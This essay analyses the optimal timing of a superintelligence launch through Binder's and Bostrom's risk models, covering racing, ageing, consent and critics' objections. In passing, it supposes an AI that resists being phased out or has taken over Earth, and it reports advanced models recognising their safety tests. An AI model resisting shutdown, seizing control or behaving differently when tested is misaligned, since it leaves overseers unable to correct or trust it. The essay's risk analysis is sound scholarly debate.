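How long a patient should wait for a better surgeon depends on how fast the disease is advancing and how fast surgeons are improving. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same comparison for AI and cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that expresses it as a formula. The only goal in Binder's model is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and reaches a good future, so the model excludes other benefits of AI, such as longer lives.

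### The best time to launch

Let r be the background hazard, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything except AI. The chance of getting through t years is then e^(−rt).

If developers launched superintelligent AI today, it would cause a catastrophe with probability p₀. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate λ, so after t years the risk of launching is:

p = p₀ × e^(−λt)

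A failed launch is an existential catastrophe, and a successful one ends all existential risk. For a launch in year t to turn out well, humanity has to survive until then and the launch has to succeed. The chance of both is:

W = e^(−rt) × (1 − p)

Differentiating W with respect to t shows whether waiting a little longer helps:

dW/dt = e^(−rt) × [λp − r(1 − p)]

The term λp is the launch risk that safety research removes per year. The term r(1 − p) is the price of waiting, which is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe strikes when a launch would have worked. Waiting is better as long as λp is larger. As p falls, λp shrinks and r(1 − p) grows, so the balance tips only once, when the two are equal:

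λp = r(1 − p), which gives p = r / (r + λ)

This is the highest launch risk worth accepting. It does not depend on today's launch risk, p₀, which affects only the length of the wait. The wait is ln(p₀ / p) / λ years, where p is the highest acceptable risk. If p₀ is already below p, the best time to launch is now.

### Four cases

The last two columns of the table assume that a launch today would carry a 50% risk.

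| Background hazard per year (r) | Rate of safety progress per year (λ) | Acceptable launch risk | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.003% | 10% | 0.03% | 74 years | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 years | 77% |
| 1.1% | 10% | 10% | 16 years | 75% |

The second row uses Ord's estimates of a 1 in 1,000 risk per century from each of nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together, these risks would justify a launch risk of only about 1 in 3,300.

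In the third row, slower safety research makes a higher launch risk acceptable because another year of waiting achieves less, but it also lowers the chance of a good outcome from 95% to 77%. Slower progress can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a background hazard of 0.1% and a launch risk that starts at 50%, the best wait is 11 years if λ is 50%, 170 years if it is 1%, and zero if it is 0.1%. Bostrom finds a similar pattern in his model, where very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch.

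If research achieved nothing and catastrophe were certain to come eventually, the acceptable launch risk would be 100%, because any chance of success would be better than waiting. The acceptance claim in its purest form depends on that certainty. If the hazard instead fell steadily, as in the earlier example with a 9.5% chance of disaster over all future years, launching AI would be safer than never launching it only if the launch risk was below 9.5%.

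The last row shows the background hazard needed to justify a launch risk of 10%. When λ is 10%, that hazard is about 1.1% a year, or 67% over a century. This is roughly 370 times the hazard in the second row.

### What climate change and war can justify

Climate change, resource scarcity and great-power war can therefore justify accepting some AI risk. How much depends on how likely they are to end humanity's future and how fast AI safety improves. A hot century full of wars would not justify that risk if people recovered from it.

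The middle estimates for climate change, scarcity and great-power war imply about a 0.17% chance of extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, or 0.0023% a year. With λ at 10%, the acceptable launch risk is about 0.02%. If we instead use the high estimate for war, a 4% chance of permanent collapse, the acceptable launch risk rises to about 0.5%.

Ord's figures for everything except AI imply a 7% risk over a century, which would make a launch risk of about 0.7% acceptable. But most of that 7% comes from engineered pandemics and other new technologies. The argument that the danger of the present course justifies AI is therefore stronger if it is based on engineered viruses than on drought or a war over Taiwan.

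### McAleese's case for delay

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the benefits and harms of delaying superintelligent AI by a year. He guessed that superintelligent AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and thought the risk might have been 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. Ord's 10% estimate was too low for this purpose because it already allowed for the safety work that people would probably do over the century.

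McAleese also guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point of risk, so that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. A year's delay would add about 0.003 points of risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural hazards, so the research would remove about 300 times as much risk as the delay added. If these were the only other dangers, even a delay of 1,000 years would add only 3 points.

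The weakest assumption here is that research removes a steady one percentage point of risk a year. McAleese expected diminishing returns to roughly cancel out the benefits of having more researchers and more realistic models to experiment on, but the last few points could be far harder to remove than the first. If research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the risk would still fall by about a point in the first year, but after 50 years it would be 18% instead of zero. With the same background hazard, Binder's formula would then give an optimal wait of about 290 years, which strengthens the case for delay, provided that anyone could wait that long.

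Other new technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. McAleese used Ord's figures to estimate their combined risk at about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. If AI came first and went well, it might protect humanity from the others, but if it came last, people would have to survive all the others and then AI as well. However, developing AI sooner would also leave less time to make it safe. McAleese preferred differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he admitted that this would need a great deal of international coordination.

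He thought war and climate change might do more harm indirectly, by making that coordination harder. People suffering from severe climate change might be "desperate to try anything that might solve the problem", including launching AI before it was ready.

### If AI leaves some dangers in place

In Binder's model a successful launch removes every other existential risk. Suppose it only lowers the background hazard from r to s. To maximise the chance of surviving to some fixed later date, the acceptable launch risk becomes:

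p = (r − s) / (r − s + λ)

Only the part of the hazard that AI removes can justify launching it. If AI halved a hazard of 0.1%, the acceptable risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%. If AI made the world more dangerous even after a successful launch, for example by unsettling the nuclear balance, no launch risk would be acceptable. The hazard s must also include any continuing danger from the AI itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of building a more capable model from the danger of keeping one in use, which grows with every month it runs.

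Solar geoengineering could cool the planet with particles spread by aircraft, but if the flights suddenly stopped, the warming would rapidly return. Researchers call this termination shock. An AI that kept the peace by constantly monitoring every army might similarly suppress a danger without removing it. If the AI failed, governments could face all the old quarrels at once, with no recent practice at settling them. However, people could phase out the particles gradually, whereas a superintelligent AI might not let anyone phase it out.

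### If collapse matters too

A nuclear war that killed four billion people would count as no loss in the model if the survivors eventually rebuilt. This assumption favours delay the most, and many people will find it hard to accept.

Counting every civilisational collapse as permanent would raise the hazard from climate change, scarcity and war to about 0.023% a year, and the acceptable launch risk to about 0.23%, which is ten times the figure for permanent losses alone but still small. The launch risk would also have to include any collapse that AI might cause, even a recoverable one.

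### If rivals are racing

The rate λ depends on how much effort developers put into safety, and a race gives them reasons to put in less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the prospect of superintelligence could set off intense competition between the United States and China. They urge the United States to work on safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

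Rivalry also raises the risk a government will accept. A government cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, so its r is larger. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of destruction by an enemy, and λ is 10%, it will accept a launch risk of up to 9%. For humanity, with r at 0.1%, the limit is 1%.

Because of this gap, safety research could even backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the launch risk from 15% to 5%. The government would have waited at 15% but now launches at 5%, long before the risk has fallen to 1%. Without the technique, it might have launched once the risk fell to 9%, which would have been worse. The research therefore does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch in the meantime.

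*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states in which more research time makes a safe launch more likely, with diminishing returns, but waiting may mean losing the race. It describes competitors who each believe they are better at safety than their rivals and use this to justify speeding up, though they cannot all be right.

### If nobody can wait that long

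Most of the waits in the table are decades long. Gan considers a leading company that could delay for about a year before its rival caught up. If λ were 10%, that delay would lower a launch risk of 50% only to about 45%.

Progress could be much faster if AI companies redirected their computing power to safety research. Nobody has measured how productive this research is, so Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety would halve the danger of any given model every 2.9 months. This corresponds to a λ of about 290% a year, 29 times the rate in Binder's first case.

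Even at that rate, the company would need at least 17 months of safety research to bring its final model below the proposed limit on monthly risk. It could fit this in because computing power keeps growing. If it worked on safety first, it could later repeat its original development schedule with a smaller share of its machines and use the rest for more safety research. If research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both the risk limit and the deadline, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

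An 8% risk is still far above the 1% in Binder's first case. But once the year is up, if a careless rival would otherwise launch with a 40% risk, it is better for the company to launch at 8%. The danger is that the rival also thinks it should launch, because it believes its own risk is 8% and the company's is 40%.

Waiting can also add to the risk. McAleese notes that as computer chips become cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligent AI, including small ones with no safety team. A pause that stopped the most careful companies but let chips improve could leave the final launch to a less careful group. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Both objections are stronger reasons to design a pause carefully, and to include hardware in it, than to launch at today's level of risk.

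### Whether growth can shorten the dangerous period

Some economists have argued that faster growth would make humanity safer even without a successful superintelligence. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, considered an economy that produces both ordinary goods and safety, such as pollution controls and secure laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, assumed that:

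hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

Here C is total consumption, H is total spending on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the hazard. In his example, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety spending raises the hazard by about 7%.

Economic growth raises the risk of catastrophe at first. But as people become richer, buying more things adds less to their happiness and staying alive becomes more valuable to them, so they move workers and scientists into safety work and the risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be near its dangerous middle. Faster growth would raise the risk for a while but bring the safe period sooner. He also found that catastrophe is inevitable if consumption increases the risk much more strongly than safety spending reduces it, and he thought this case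 was "surprisingly possible".

A later paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), gives a simpler argument. If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a dangerous stage that lasts a century carries a 9.5% total risk, and one that lasts 50 years carries 4.9%. If progress stopped permanently during that stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

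In their own simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and leaping ten years ahead in technology raises this by only about 0.7 percentage points. Such a leap would justify an extra one-off risk of at most 1.1%, so AI that advanced the world by a decade but had a 5% chance of destroying it would lower humanity's overall chance of survival.

The result is also much weaker for transition risk, which is the kind that matters most in launching AI. Speed makes no difference to the total risk if each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly people develop it, and can increase the total if hurried development is more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and add that their argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. A newer version, *Existential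 Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good argument against halting all technical progress, but it is little help in deciding whether to hurry one unusually dangerous technology.

### Thorstad's doubts about a temporary danger

David Thorstad disputes the idea that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils" in *High risk, low reward*. He considers Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for it, but raises several objections:

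- The model blames consumption for the danger. People who expect a catastrophe this century mostly fear engineered diseases and AI, which come from advances in technology.
- Spending more on safety does not always buy it. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it.
- Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best way. In practice, each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety, and politicians who face an election soon have little reason to protect distant generations.

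Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model makes technology the source of danger, which answers the first objection well, and they think the model survives Thorstad's criticism. The third objection is harder to answer, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. A commenter in a forum discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich it is. The great powers of 2026 are far richer than those of 1914 and are still building weapons.

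Thorstad is also unconvinced by other reasons to expect safety soon. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so sharply. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but he doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent AI that had already taken over Earth.

These doubts matter because the value of surviving a dangerous century depends on what comes after it. Humanity can expect about four more centuries on average if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, but nearly 1,000 if it stays at 0.1%. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 16 extra centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries before dropping to 0.1%, but less than half a century if it lasts 20 centuries.

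Thorstad deliberately sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks. Binder's model assumes that AI will do this, so Thorstad's objections do not refute it. They do make it harder to assume that people could make the world safe by themselves if AI only made them richer and better informed.

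## Deciding for the sake of people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. Binder's model does not count these deaths because humanity survives them, but Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on them. He takes the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, and applies it to the people alive today.

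Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette, but a patient with severe heart disease will die soon without an operation, so even a dangerous one may be worth having. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, because ageing will kill them if nothing else does.

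### The simplest version of the bet

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is about 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

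Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

These limits are far above the 1% limit in Binder's first case, where humanity's survival was the only goal. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

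### How long to wait

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, with λ again standing for the rate of safety progress. In Bostrom's model, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

If m₁ were zero, this would be Binder's formula with ordinary death as the background hazard. A life expectancy of 40 years implies an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If research lowers the risk by 10% each year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

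The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from Bostrom's paper. The last column assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, because few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly fall in risk | All years count equally | Future discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | The same, with extra years worth less |
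|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years for the 31-year wait in the last row, but its own formula gives 31.4.

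Discounting matters because most of the benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

The prospect of better lives does not justify every risk when waiting is possible. With the same discount rate and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good life after a successful launch would be, because people must survive the launch to enjoy that life.

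Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away and the launch risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for a year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, developers do best to wait 1.3 years after the system is ready before launching it. If they could also choose how quickly to build it, they would do best to build it at once and then pause for about four years.

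The assumption that progress will come in a sudden burst may be too hopeful. A more capable system gives researchers more to study, but it may also be better at recognising their tests, as some versions of o3 already were. The plan also requires someone to hold back a finished system for years. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for even 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

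### Why the argument is mainly about ageing

Climate change and war barely affect these results. Suppose that climate change, scarcity and great-power war together added 0.1 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of death, and that superintelligence would remove this risk along with ageing. That is more than the earlier middle estimates imply, even if every global catastrophe killed everyone. The highest launch risk at which launching now is better than never launching would rise only from 97.1% to 97.3%. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the best level of risk at which to launch would rise from 18.6% to 19.2%.

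Now suppose that AI removed the 0.1% danger but did nothing about ageing. The yearly chance of death would fall from 2.6% to 2.5%, and life expectancy would rise from 38.5 years to 40. The limit would be:

1 − 0.025/0.026 = about 4%

If people could wait while the launch risk fell by 10% a year, the limit would be about 0.8%. With the middle estimate of 0.023% a year for civilisational collapse, instead of 0.1%, the limit would be about 0.9% even if people could not wait, and that assumes a collapse would kill everyone.

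Anyone who would accept a 20% or 50% risk for the sake of people alive today is therefore relying on AI to slow or cure ageing. When Bach said "Per default, we are dead", he was talking about the end of a civilisation, which ageing does not cause. But the statement is also true of each person alive today, and the certainty of their deaths makes a gamble attractive.

The 2.5% hazard also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It comes from dividing one by 40, as if people were equally likely to die at any age. Most people are still far from old age, so the actual rate is lower. The world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.75% of its population each year. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the risk at which another year's delay stops being worthwhile from 18.6% to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the 0.75% rate applies only to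 the next few years.

A cure for ageing might also come without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could considerably delay the best launch date. If people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would still be alive then.

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, complained that the paper models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The complaint is a good one because the case for haste depends heavily on this probability. Specialised AI for medical research could offer some of the same benefit with much less risk of losing control.

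### How much risk extra wealth can justify

Advanced AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considered a planner who can use AI to speed up economic growth, at a constant yearly risk of human extinction, and must decide when to stop. As Bostrom notes, the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

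Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Suppose also that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Using AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10% but also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. The planner should therefore continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

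| Effect of doubling consumption on the value of an extra dollar | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

In the second row, people soon get most of the benefit money can bring them, so they have little reason to keep risking their lives for more. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a similar change in priorities leads richer societies to give up more for safety.

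Jones found that the planner would accept far more risk if AI also lowered death rates. In his model, longer lives can justify risks that greater wealth alone would not, which is consistent with Bostrom's results.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. Someone with eight years left has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. Under Bostrom's formula, if the launch risk falls by 10% a year, that person would do best to launch when the risk is about 54%, while someone with 60 years left would do best to wait until it is about 13%. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose and more to gain from a better life.

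Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do. This usually favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for a safer one. It would favour a later launch if people who reach 70 have already had a full life and would gain little from more years. Bostrom rejects that idea, which he suspects seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

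The model also assumes that everyone would receive the new treatments. If only 1% of people did, the other 99% would be taking a risk for somebody else's benefit. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 54 years, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97% to 25%.

Some failures could be worse than death. A commenter on LessWrong worried about AI that obeys a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model gives no extra weight to such outcomes. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%.

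### Future generations

The person-affecting view gives no weight to people who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is surprised to see Bostrom reason from this view, because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He also accuses Bostrom of making it easy to deflect criticism, since if critics attack his conclusions as reckless, he can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

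In the discussion on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not claim the person-affecting view was correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that the parts are worth studying separately. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom told Habryka that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

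That is a fair description of governments, but it doesn't address Habryka's main point, because someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

Even a modest concern for future generations changes the answer a great deal. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, people concerned only with their own lifespans do best to wait eight months, and can expect about 1,120 more years. Those willing to accept 1,008 years can wait 11 years, which lowers the launch risk from about 19% at eight months to 6%. The longer wait still does serious harm, since in the model about a quarter of people now alive would die before the launch.

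### Children, relatives and the survival of the world

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what living people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Häggström makes a similar criticism. He suspects most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked how large a risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

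Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might prefer an earlier one to save her. This seems reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it does not work for the wish that humanity continue, because extinction would frustrate that wish for young and old alike. Bostrom said in the forum discussion that this preference belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

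It is hard to say how strong the wish is. One of Bostrom's defenders pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. But more people did so when the researchers drew their attention to the long-term consequences, so neither side can safely claim to know what most people would want after careful thought.

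### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, however good the odds are, and Häggström argues that developers of superintelligence need something similar from the people whose lives they would risk. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes a little too far, so he proposes requiring the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist.

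Kulveit raised a related objection, that the surgery comparison puts the decision in the hands of a social planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that an analysis can help whoever makes the choice without settling who that should be. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves the comparison much weaker as an argument for going ahead, because people who refuse this operation face the same risk as those who agree to it.

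Consent can also count against delay, because people who die while waiting for a safer launch may not have agreed to wait. Some of Bostrom's defenders argued that a government that blocks medical progress harms those who would otherwise have lived, just as stopping a surgeon from operating harms the patient. A critic answered that these people lose a possible benefit, which is different from being harmed. Most people think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly risk than to withhold a possible cure, but a government still needs a good reason to withhold one.

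A worldwide majority would not settle the matter either. Younger people would suffer much of the harm from a failed early launch, and older people much of the harm from a delay, so whichever group was larger could impose its choice on the other.

### A 97% chance that everyone dies

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The simple model therefore treats two bets alike:

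- Everyone dies with a 97% probability, and otherwise everyone lives for another 1,400 years.
- Exactly 97% of people die for certain, and the other 3% live for another 1,400 years.

A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that nearly everyone would find the second bet monstrous. But the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children or preserve what people have made. The commenter argued that if the second bet is unacceptable, the first must be too.

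Bostrom gave three answers. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, and he never meant that such a risk was acceptable. His later models include considerations that the simple one omits. Killing a random group of people may also differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The second bet also leaves some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality.

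The first answer is fair, and the paper warns that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The second answer helps less than it seems to. The later models make each person more cautious about their own life, but they still give no extra weight to everyone dying together. The best level of risk at which to launch can remain high even when people can wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then in the version that counts all years equally, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%.

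Killing people is morally different from allowing a risk, but this gives developers only a limited defence. A company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing a technology to develop.
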